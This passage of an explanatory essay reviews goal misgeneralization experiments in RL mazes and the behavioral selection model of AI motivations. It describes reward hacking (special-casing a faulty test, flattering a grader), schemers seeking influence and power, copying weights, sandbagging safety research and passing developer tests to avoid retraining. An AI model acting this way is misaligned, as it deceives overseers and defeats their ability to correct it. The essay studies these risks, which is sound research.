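In training, the corner and the end wall matched the intended goal perfectly, while keys, which come before the open chest in the causal chain, matched it only roughly. In Langosco and colleagues' test mazes, where keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though many were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in its on-screen inventory.

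Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to pursue keys because they picked up keys more often than they opened chests. That difference was probably large only early in training. When chests are plentiful, a competent agent soon uses nearly every key it finds, so it opens chests about as often as it picks up keys.

The agent may instead have learned a routine of collecting the keys first and then opening the chests, without pursuing keys for their own sake. This routine loses almost no reward in training, because every key is worth taking eventually and, with a discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 50 steps later lowers its value by only 5%. In the test mazes, an agent with this routine would collect useless keys because it had never needed to stop collecting them in training.

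The published results for this game are descriptions of typical behaviour and graphs of average return, which was much lower in the test mazes than in training. If the designers simply swapped the numbers of keys and chests, an agent could open as many chests in the test mazes as in training, because the scarcer item sets the limit. An agent that completed the routine should then have lost little return. The drop suggests that agents often failed to complete the routine, perhaps because they ran out of time, got stuck trying to reach the icons, or had no tendency to seek out chests. Only the last explanation would support the key-collecting goal over the routine.

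In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the game, agents that misgeneralized scored highly on the proxy goal in the test mazes, which confirms that they gathered keys. Both readings predict this result. A better test would start the agent with a full inventory in a maze that has chests but no loose keys. An agent with the routine should walk straight to a chest, while an agent that pursues keys should wander or head for the icons. Experimenters could also compare the agent's route with those of two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as fast as possible and one that opens chests as fast as possible.

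Keys can also attract an agent for reasons unrelated to the reward in the maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model prompted to reach a goal in a gridworld. The model always fetched the key and reached the goal when a locked door blocked the way, but it also picked up the key in 17% of runs where the key had no use. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

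### Shields, trees and a misleading guide

Shah and colleagues designed a game in which the useless object had once been essential. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns 1, and a monster that catches the agent without a shield costs it 1. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield never earns reward, so shields are upstream of a loss avoided:

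shield held → monster destroyed → no penalty

One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained on 200-step episodes collected fewer shields and more apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost the same as the 200-step group, and once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

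The path from shield to reward has the same length for all three groups. The groups differed in whether training included enough time without monsters, when shields have no further effect. The 25-step agents did not ignore apples altogether, and Shah and colleagues place their goal in the middle of a range between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while monsters are present". In early versions, the agents ran away from the monsters, so the designers made the monsters faster. Because the example needed this tuning, it shows that this failure can happen, but not how often to expect it.

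The essay *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists several goals that might all do well in the short episodes:

- collect shields and apples;
- collect apples, and also shields while there are monsters;
- collect exactly five shields, then apples.

The first is the simplest and the closest to what the agents did. The essay suggests that a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to find one. A reader's comment on the essay proposes that the order in which an agent learns things matters more. The shield game does not show which idea is right, because collecting shields is both simple and useful from the start.

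In another of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which regrow faster when more of them are standing. The agent learns continuously and the world never resets. Chopping affects reward by two paths:

chop → reward now

chop → fewer trees → slower regrowth → less reward later

At first the agent was so bad at chopping that the number of trees usually stayed at ten. As it improved, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the world and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when at least seven trees were standing. The agent learned the effect of the short path before that of the long one, as one would expect if causal distance mattered. But the effect of the long path was also delayed, and the agent could hardly observe it until it had become good at chopping, so we can't tell from this result whether distance,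 delay or lack of observations explains the order.

Shah and colleagues also report a case that was not designed as a demonstration. An agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. In training, another player visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. Following was an upstream step toward reward because it brought the agent to the right sphere. When the researchers replaced that player with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed and accumulated negative reward, whereas acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

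This agent could observe its past reward, so it had the information it needed to correct itself. The result suggests that an agent that can observe its reward may not treat it as evidence about what to pursue. An agent might also ignore the number it sees in Hubinger's proposed experiment with a reward display.

A similar mistake occurred without any reinforcement learning on the task. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, the model first asked, "What's 6?" Asking had been necessary in every example, and the model still did it when it was no longer needed.

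### Colour against shape

To rule out position as a proxy, Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both colour and shape are off the causal path, because touching the object earns the reward whatever it looks like.

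Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out where this preference came from. They noticed that the original game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. So they built a simpler version with small mazes and purely coloured objects, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's initial parameters and its training mazes.

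Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line. These preferences seem to result from how computers store colour. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. A red line on a black background doesn't appear in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid detects only the gem.

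To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents trained on the yellow line a choice between a red line and a green one, on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured green over red also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The random seed alone could therefore change which goal an agent appeared to have. It also produced one rare exception among 512 agents trained to find a white line, a highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

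Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching it and -0.1 for every other step. In tests with unfamiliar pairs of objects, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. The cross shape had the most influence, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least.

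Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Brown and Young drew each square of the maze 16 pixels wide. Langosco and colleagues' version had mazes of up to 25 × 25 squares, so in a 64-pixel-wide image, each square of the largest mazes was less than 3 pixels wide. At that size, the agent may not have been able to make out shapes well enough to prefer one. The studies also used different colours, backgrounds and networks, so different objects stood out in each colour grid.

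The two results may be compatible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line over the yellow gem were those that relied on the green grid. Both objects appear in that grid, so if this is right, these agents chose by shape when they could see both objects equally well. Nobody has tested this explanation on Brown and Young's agents.

These studies reveal a possible problem for experiments on causal distance. If agents preferred keys to chests, the cause might be the keys' position on the path, but it might also be that keys are brighter or stay clearer when the image is shrunk.

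### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young mainly asked how an agent's training history shapes its goals. They trained 298 agents in one or two stages. A two-stage agent might learn to find a blue diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second. In 190 of the 298 training sequences, at least one stage also included a distractor, an object that earned no reward. They tested each agent for 100 episodes in each of 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects.

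The researchers first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent. They used three quarters of an agent's pairwise choices to give each object a score, like a chess rating. They then used the scores to predict the remaining choices. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs. This figure measures how consistent the preferences were, not how well training history predicts them.

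Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the network with ten numbers, collected in a vector w. If φ is a list of 0s and 1s that records an object's features, the object's value to the agent is

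v = φ · S w

where the matrix S represents how readily the agent learns about each feature, and how learning about one feature affects another. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

exp(vₐ) / [ exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1 ]

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object. To simulate a training stage, the model repeatedly adjusts w in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach its goal. With no distractor, this continues until the goal's value is 1/τ, where τ is a fixed constant that reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. If training runs to that point, the total change in w is

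Δw = [ (1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] Sᵀφ

where φ and v belong to the goal object, and v is its value before the stage begins. The formula divides up the shortfall in the goal's value among its features, and features that are easier to learn get more of it.

A simplified case, with τ = 1 and all features equally easy to learn, reproduces the main effects:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
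|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

By the start of the second stage, the agent values red at 0.5, so the value of a red cross only has to rise by 0.5 to reach 1. Red and cross each gain half of that increase. The agent ends up valuing crosses at 0.25, half as much as if it had trained on the red cross alone, and it still values diamonds.

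In the fitted model, how easily agents learn a feature varies widely, with values of 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. Starting from zero, training on a red cross would give a blue cross a value of about 0.90 and a red ring only about 0.35, which reproduces the preference for shape.

The model, which has 57 fitted parameters shared by all the agents, correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 87.71% of pairs. Its accuracy was 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded the outcome of reaching neither object. A version that considered only the last stage of training was less accurate, at 77.28% with that outcome and 71.69% without it. A version that considered both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, at 87.10% and 78.58%. An agent's history therefore matters a good deal in these mazes, and the order of the stages matters much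 less.

The experiments used one type of network, one training algorithm and a single random seed for each training sequence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some individual agents would have turned out differently with another seed, though this matters less for averages over many agents.

All of Brown and Young's goal objects are equally far from the reward, since touching the right one earns it immediately. Their results do suggest that distance could have an indirect effect. If a designer taught an agent to collect keys before introducing chests, a lasting preference for keys might hinder learning about chests. The agent would then favour the step further from the reward, but because of the order of training.

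### The detour test

A choice between two objects at equal distances shows which one an agent prefers, but not how strongly. The detour test measures what an agent will give up to reach a proxy, by placing the proxy off the route to something else the agent pursues and lengthening the detour until the agent stops making it. Testing several proxies this way can also show whether an agent pursues one of them, a few, or everything that accompanied reward in training.

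Suppose each step reduces the reward by 0.1, as in Brown and Young's mazes, and reaching the chest gives a reward of 1. If an agent will take up to four extra steps to get a useless key, but no more, it values the key at roughly 0.4. An agent that values keys only for opening chests shouldn't take any extra steps if it understands that the key is useless.

The test works only if detours substantially reduce the agent's return. In Langosco and colleagues' version of keys and chests, a 50-step delay reduces the value of a chest by about 5%, unless the episode runs out of time first. Their agents collected surplus keys, but this is therefore only weak evidence that the agents valued keys highly.

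Experiments also need to control for accidental contact. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so an experimenter should first measure how often an agent touches a proxy it cannot see.

A reflex to approach any nearby key could also produce misleading results, because the agent would make short detours and ignore distant keys just as if it were weighing the length of each detour. To distinguish the two, the experimenter could put the key close to the agent but behind a one-way door, so that the return journey is long. A reflex would depend on how near the key is, while an agent that weighs the length of the detour should respond to the whole trip. None of the experiments in this section varied detour length in this way.

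### Whether distance itself has an effect

The experiments differ in where the proxy is, but none of them lengthened the causal path while leaving everything else unchanged.

| Experiment | Learned proxy | Position on the graph | What the experimenters varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Moving right (policy), end wall (value function) | Upstream, side branch | How often, or how far, the coin moved in training |
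| Cheese in the corner | Top right corner | Side branch | Size of the region containing the cheese |
| Keys and chests | Keys | Upstream | Ratio of keys to chests |
| Shields and monsters | Shields | Upstream | Length of training episodes |
| Coloured shapes | Colour or shape | Side branch | Colours, shapes, seeds, order of training |

No test let the agent raise its recorded score without doing the task, so an agent that pursued the score would have looked just like one that pursued the coin or the chest. The lack of downstream proxies in the table is therefore not evidence that agents rarely learn them.

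The table also leaves out agents whose reward function was faulty. Marklund and colleagues describe one that played the Atari game *Private Eye* and moved back and forth beneath a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. It had trained on a learned reward function that seems to have rewarded it for nearly catching the suspect, so it was doing what earned reward in training, although its behaviour resembles the pursuit of an upstream step.

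Three literature searches found no study that varies only the number of intermediate steps and measures the goal an agent learns, though one may exist. The closest work was by Zhai and colleagues, who rewarded agents for intermediate steps and measured how quickly the agents learned.

An experiment that adds causal steps between an agent's actions and its reward must make those steps visible to the agent, and the agent must be able to skip them and fail. If the steps existed only in hidden game code, two agents trained from the same random seed, one with the steps and one without, would receive the same images and rewards and end up with identical parameters.

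One suitable task would be a maze with a key, four levers and a chest. The agent has to take the key, pull some of the levers in a fixed order, and then open the chest. Four versions of the task require 0, 1, 2 or 4 levers, and the remaining levers do nothing. The other conditions would stay fixed as follows:

- **Delay:** the shortest successful route from the key to the chest takes 24 moves in every maze.
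- **Reliability:** every required step always works. If steps could fail, a longer path would need more reliable links to succeed equally often overall, so the experimenter could not hold both quantities constant.
- **Visibility:** all the objects are the same size and equally bright, and the experimenter shuffles their colours and shapes among the steps from one agent to the next. Used objects disappear, so the agent needs no memory to see how far it has got.
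- **Training history:** every agent starts with the same number of successful demonstrations and then trains on the whole task at once, until it succeeds in 95% of mazes. Without the demonstrations, agents would seldom complete the longer versions by chance.

The test would begin when only the chest remains to be opened. Useless spare copies of the key and the levers lie off the route, and each extra move carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that has merely learned a routine should go on to the chest, while one that pursues an earlier step for its own sake should turn back for a spare. The longest detour it will make measures the strength of that goal.

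If goals form close to the agent's first actions, agents should take the longest detours for the key in every version. If goals form close to the reward, agents should take the longest detours for the last required lever, and their detours for the key should get shorter as the path gets longer. If appearance matters most, detours should depend on the objects' colour and shape, wherever the objects are on the path. If agents treat every step only as a means, they shouldn't turn back for any object.

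Results in the colour experiments varied widely between random seeds, so each version would need many agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified runs took about 40 minutes each on a graphics processor, so 100 agents for each of the four versions would take about 270 hours of processor time. Two further sets of runs would keep the number of levers fixed, one with a longer route and the other with links that sometimes fail. They would show how any effect of causal path length compares with the effects of delay and reliability.

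## How a goal's place on the causal graph affects its selection

The agents in these mazes had no information about their own training, but a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write code may have learned that a program tests its code, that the results change its parameters, and that the developers will later deploy it. For such a model, the causal path continues past the reward, so even a goal about the distant future could lead it to score well now. Many more goals then fit the same training behaviour.

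In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to use these goals' positions on the causal graph to predict which ones training will favour.

### Motivations that bring about their own selection

The model's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside an AI that affects its actions, such as a circuit that makes a robot more likely to reach for trash when it is nearby. A pattern's influence is how much it changes the probabilities of the AI's actions, and in how many contexts. One could measure it by disabling the pattern and recording how far those probabilities shift. Training "selects" a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

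A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours whatever actions the AI believes will lead to some outcome X. The outcome can range from long-term power to a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term to describe behaviour, without claiming that the network contains anything structured like a goal.

A motivation's fitness and prior determine whether it ends up with influence. Its fitness is how much the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. The prior covers everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others, such as habits left over from earlier training. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, in which a hypothesis needs both a reasonable prior and a good fit to the data.

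A simple calculation illustrates the balance. Suppose each update multiplies a motivation's influence by exp(ηR), where R is the average reward its behaviour earns and η is a small constant. After N updates, the influence of motivation A relative to motivation B is

(prior of A / prior of B) × exp[ ηN (R_A − R_B) ]

If A starts with a thousandth of B's influence and η is 0.01, A needs about 13,800 updates to catch up when it earns 0.05 more reward than B, and about 1,380 when it earns 0.5 more. Real networks don't store motivations in separate compartments, but the calculation shows why a small advantage in fitness may not overcome the prior in a short training run. The toy model of how reward-seeking grows in *Physics of RL* (2026) also starts from behavioural selection.

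### Reading fitness from the graph

Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is a coding agent. Its reward on each task is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades the code. In simplified form, the path is:

code written → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips

Reward leads to influence because the training algorithm strengthens the patterns that favoured the rewarded actions. "Influence in deployment" means only that a pattern still affects the AI's behaviour once the AI is in use. Power over the world is a separate node further downstream. Paperclips stand for any long-term outcome an AI might want.

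One can estimate a motivation's fitness by working out which actions it would favour, then following the causal graph to see how much those actions raise its influence in deployment. A competent AI that pursues X will raise X and some of the causes of X, so it may often be enough to check whether those changes also raise the motivation's influence.

Suppose an agent faces ten tests worth 0.1 each, and a grader awards up to 1 more. One test contains an error, so only faulty code passes it. An agent that cares only about correct tests earns 0.9 from the tests and perhaps 0.6 from the grader, for a total of 1.5. An agent that also writes a special case for the faulty test and flatters the grader can earn 2. When the reward is flawed like this, the intended goal is less fit than some of its rivals. Mallen and Shlegeris don't think this rules out the intended goal, because training seldom reaches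 the best possible behaviour, and a few weak unintended motivations could earn the missing reward.

They call a node causally close to selection if it explains much of the variation in selection through a mechanism with few nodes. They measure this closeness backward from selection, whereas causal distance in the maze examples ran from action to reward. Closeness depends on both the number of nodes and the reliability of the links, but the definition doesn't specify which matters more.

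### Three kinds of highly fit motivation

Fitness-seekers pursue selection itself or a close cause of it. The best-known example is the reward-seeker, an AI that reasons about what its reward process rewards and acts to get that reward. In the basic graph, reward is the only cause of selection, so an agent that maximises reward also maximises its fitness. An influence-seeker pursues influence in deployment directly and would give up reward to keep that influence.

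*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds a node between reward and selection, because many algorithms strengthen an action according to the discounted return from that point on. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent can get a reward of 1 immediately or 1.5 five steps later. The delayed reward contributes only 1.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.89 to the return, so training favours taking the immediate one. An agent that maximised total reward on the episode would wait for the larger reward, making it slightly less fit than an agent that maximised the return on each action. When a single undiscounted reward arrives at the end, as is common for language models, the two goals lead to the same behaviour.

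Schemers pursue a consequence of being selected. An AI that wants paperclips in the long run may seek reward now to gain influence in deployment, then use that influence to gain the power to make paperclips. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming uses a narrower definition, which requires the AI to seek power for itself or for other AIs. An AI that scored well only so that its developers would get raises would be a schemer under Mallen and Shlegeris's definition but not under Carlsmith's. The line between schemers and reward-seekers is also blurred, since an AI might want reward for every copy of its parameters. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) discusses this possibility.

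A goal this far downstream could arise because goals don't come with time limits. In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, Carlsmith imagines an AI that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and comes to care whether anyone ever solves it. If it spent the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, training would penalise it. If it understood how training works, it might solve the problem now to keep its goal intact, and training would then reward it.

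The remaining possibility is a combination of goals far upstream, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. A coding agent might have one motivation to pass faulty tests, another to please the grader and a third to write tidy code. None of these earns the maximum reward alone, but a combination with the right weights can. Each motivation has to match the reward only where it affects behaviour, so even a fixed rule can be part of a highly fit combination.

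These motivations can produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards. Developers can tell some of them apart with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful.

| Motivation | Position on the graph | Response to an honest test | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Just upstream of selection | Takes the reward | Continues to do what training would reward |
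| Influence-seeking | At selection | Declines, to avoid retraining | Protects its influence |
| Scheming | Downstream of selection | Usually declines, for the same reason | Seeks long-term power |
| Combination of upstream goals | Well upstream of selection | Depends on the goals | Depends on the goals, and may resemble training |

The predictions assume an AI that understands its situation and believes the offer.

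### When a correlate stops working

Some goals are on neither side of selection. Suppose the training software also writes each reward to a log file. Passing tests then has two effects:

tests passed → reward used in training → influence in deployment

tests passed → reward in the log file

If an AI wants high numbers in the log and can't edit it, its best plan is to pass the tests, and training strengthens that motivation. If it can edit the log, it may do so instead of passing the tests, but the edit doesn't change the reward used in training. How strongly training favors this motivation therefore depends on what the AI can do. A few of the keys-and-chests agents made a similar mistake when they spent the episode trying to reach the key icons on the screen.

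A chain of linear relationships shows how far correlation alone can support a goal. Give every node a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let each depend on the one before it:

Xᵢ₊₁ = 0.95 Xᵢ + independent noise

Neighbouring nodes have a correlation of 0.95, and nodes k links apart have a correlation of 0.95ᵏ. A node four links from reward correlates with it at 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, and a node ten links away at about 0.60. If neighbouring nodes had a correlation of 0.99 instead, a node four links from reward would correlate with it at about 0.96.

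An agent can do fairly well by pursuing a node whose correlation with reward is 0.81. Suppose it compares 100 ordinary plans with normally distributed results and picks the one with the highest value of that node. The node's value will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the reward will be about 2.0. If the agent chose by reward directly, the reward would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average.

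The correlation is the same whether the node is upstream or downstream of the reward, but the effect of intervening on the node differs. Forcing an upstream node up by 1 raises the reward by 0.81 on average, while forcing a downstream node up by 1 doesn't change the reward at all. The downstream correlation held in training only because the agent had no way to affect the node except through the reward. An agent that searches harder, or has more options, is more likely to find another way to affect the node.

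Upstream goals avoid that problem, but their link to reward can break outside the range of values seen in training, as it does with surplus keys. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore require the correlation to still hold under the AI's own optimisation, meaning that intervening on the causes of X must improve selection.

Schemers are vulnerable in the same way as the AI that wants high numbers in the log. In the basic graph, a schemer that wants paperclips can get them only by being selected. But if it could get more paperclips by copying its parameters to another computer, or by deliberately doing poor work on safety research, it might accept less influence in deployment. It might also mistake a test for a real chance to escape, and training would then weaken the motivation.

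### What a distant goal demands

An agent with a rule such as "approach any visible key" needs to recognise keys. An agent that pursues paperclips by way of reward, deployment and then power has to know how each step leads to the next and work out what to do now. If its knowledge is poor, its behaviour earns less reward, so downstream goals depend more on how good the AI's decisions are.

A theorem about world models makes part of this precise. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals in a finite environment that it observes completely. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. The agent's choices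 then suffice to estimate the probability P that any given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of depth 10, 0.07 for depth 100 and 0.02 for depth 1,000. An agent that achieves deeper goals must therefore have learned more accurately how its environment behaves, even if its design doesn't include a world model.

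The proof recovers this knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. With its first move, the agent must commit to the door opening either at most k times in ten pulls or more than k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome, which is "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. This switching point shows that the probability is near 0.7.

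Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such knowledge if it pursues only the immediate results of its next action. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model's average error fell at roughly the rate in the formula as agents mastered deeper goals, although every agent still failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and to environments they can only partly observe. The extended theorem also requires agents to be competent at fewer goals than the original does.

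Depth here is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve, so additional steps of game code would not increase it. The theorem also requires competence at many goals. A network that has memorised one route to one chest may complete a long sequence without having learned much about the maze. The theorem shows that the policy contains information about the environment, but the agent may not use that information to plan.

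Even so, it supports the view that distant goals are demanding when situations vary. Small maze-running networks probably lack the knowledge to connect their moves with anything beyond the episode. Language models acquire much of that knowledge from text before reinforcement learning begins, so the same causal graph could favour upstream goals in a maze-running network and goals nearer selection in a language model. Nobody has tested this comparison directly.

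Knowing how training works in general may not be enough for a schemer. It also has to recognise whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, and developers can make that difficult.

### Covering new situations

Upstream goals have the opposite weakness, which is that each applies to few tasks. Suppose a coding agent trains on 200 kinds of task and learns a separate rule for each. It may have no rule that applies to the 201st kind. But if it knows what the grader is likely to reward, a weak motivation to seek reward will lead it to good actions at once, and training will strengthen that motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris expect this to happen each time training introduces an unfamiliar task, so many kinds of task can strengthen a general motivation, while only one strengthens each narrow rule.

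They compare general motivations to the general patterns that language models learn because those patterns help with so many passages of text. A reader of their essay replied that language models also memorise some passages word for word, and that larger models seem to memorise a larger share. Narrow rules might therefore survive alongside general motivations. The pressure towards generality also depends on how varied the rewards are. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one upstream goal for each may be enough.

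Redwood Research concludes that fitness-seeking has an advantage over both scheming and a combination of upstream goals. Unlike the combination, it covers every task with a single goal, and the AI can skip the reasoning that a schemer needs to get from a goal such as making paperclips to pursuing reward. This would put the most likely goals close to selection, though Redwood Research calls the outcome far from certain. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) judges that the misalignment of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

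### Pressures other than fitness

If several motivations are equally fit, which one is selected depends on the prior. Arguments about the prior support different conclusions, and most of them rely on rough estimates.

Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training could pick whichever is simplest to represent. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* estimates how many parameters this could save. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. But a schemer would need to understand honesty and reward anyway, so a simpler goal saves parameters only in specifying which concept is the goal. If the network has 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to specify one on average. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about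 50 parameters.

A schemer needs extra computation to work out that scoring well serves its long-term goal, and to keep checking whether it is time to act on that goal. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps of computation in sequence. If deciding to seek reward takes ten of them, it uses 0.1% of the computation, while having a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the extra computation matters more, but the two percentages measure different resources, and a schemer could store its decision to seek reward instead of deriving it each time. Carlsmith also warns that both effects may be too small to influence training.

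There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which might make a schemer more likely than a reward-seeker. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects this reasoning by applying it to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Vastly more functions fit those examples and fail elsewhere than fit them and add correctly, yet networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems. Researchers have deliberately made networks that fit their training data and fail on new data, but ordinary training does not produce them.

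Counting the possible goals is uninformative without some account of how training selects among them, as with the goals that fit a maze agent's training data. Carlsmith puts some weight on a looser version of the counting argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, but treats it mainly as a reason to remain uncertain.

**Pretraining.** Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and much of its later behaviour still reflects this. Many models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned them more reward. Because an untried action earns no reward, training cannot strengthen the motivation behind it. Pretraining can also favour the intended goal if the text clearly describes how the AI should behave. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the effect of imitation to shrink as developers apply more reinforcement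 learning.

**Disuse.** In training, a schemer that wants paperclips may never do anything except seek reward. The parts of the network that would make it stop when a better route to paperclips appeared have no effect on its score, so training does not select for preserving them. If they decay from disuse, the schemer becomes a reward-seeker, and reward changes from a means to an end. According to ISRL (2026), the psychologist Gordon Allport described a human parallel in 1937: a workman who still does careful work after his security has stopped depending on it.

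In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would probably come to love well-stacked bricks. The opposing view is that the altruist's values should survive, because they already motivate the best possible stacking and the machine has only skills left to improve, but Carlsmith doubts that values and skills are separate enough for this. The original goal might also drift. A schemer that wants staples is as motivated to score well as one that wants paperclips, so training would not prevent a change from one goal to the other.

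The argument from disuse may apply further upstream than reward. If passing the tests always earned the full reward, an AI would never need the part of its reasoning that connects tests with reward, and that part could decay too. If so, a goal would move upstream until it reached a node whose link to reward sometimes fails in training, because the AI would still need to check that link. This is an extrapolation, and no experiment has tracked a goal moving upstream like this.

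### What the model leaves out

The basic graph describes a single episode and leaves out the order of events in training, which can matter. An AI that tried a trick early on and was penalized may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. Each update changes the parameters only slightly, so a fitter motivation may be out of reach if the intermediate steps don't raise the reward. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with family could make that person care mainly about the far future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out such a path in a network with a vast number of parameters, and notes that people once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve by small steps. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model would help little if training depends strongly on its history.

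The causal graph also needs to be corrected to include developers' testing. Developers test a model before releasing it and change the training if they dislike what they find, so reward is not the only cause of selection. A good test could expose a reward-seeker, which would then lose fitness. Ideally this favours the intended goal, but influence-seekers and schemers also have a reason to pass the tests. Redwood Research warns that developers who repeatedly train away visible reward-seeking may end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer instead. Grading an AI's steps instead of their outcomes wouldn't remove the problem, since a schemer has reason to satisfy whatever standard determines its selection.

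*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* raises a more basic doubt about whether an AI's goal has an exact place on a causal graph at all. It uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's pond, small black dots are nearly always flies, so snapping at dots and snapping at flies are equally good for survival. The essay holds that there is no precise fact about which the frog is after, only a pattern of behaviour that people describe in terms of goals. Mallen and Shlegeris could accept much of this, because what they call motivations are descriptions of behaviour. The two descriptions of the frog still make different predictions, which an experimenter can test by offering it a black pellet.

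Reflection may be the most important omission. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the original essay, expected it to be among the main influences on what powerful AIs want. Carlsmith describes an AI whose training on gold coins leaves it with a jumble of impulses in favour of coins. When it later tries to make sense of them, it might decide that it really wants as many coins as possible for all time. Its goal would then have moved far downstream without any training update that favoured the move. Carlsmith adds that people who reflect on their values often still choose short-term goals, so reflection could also lead an AI to short-term goals.

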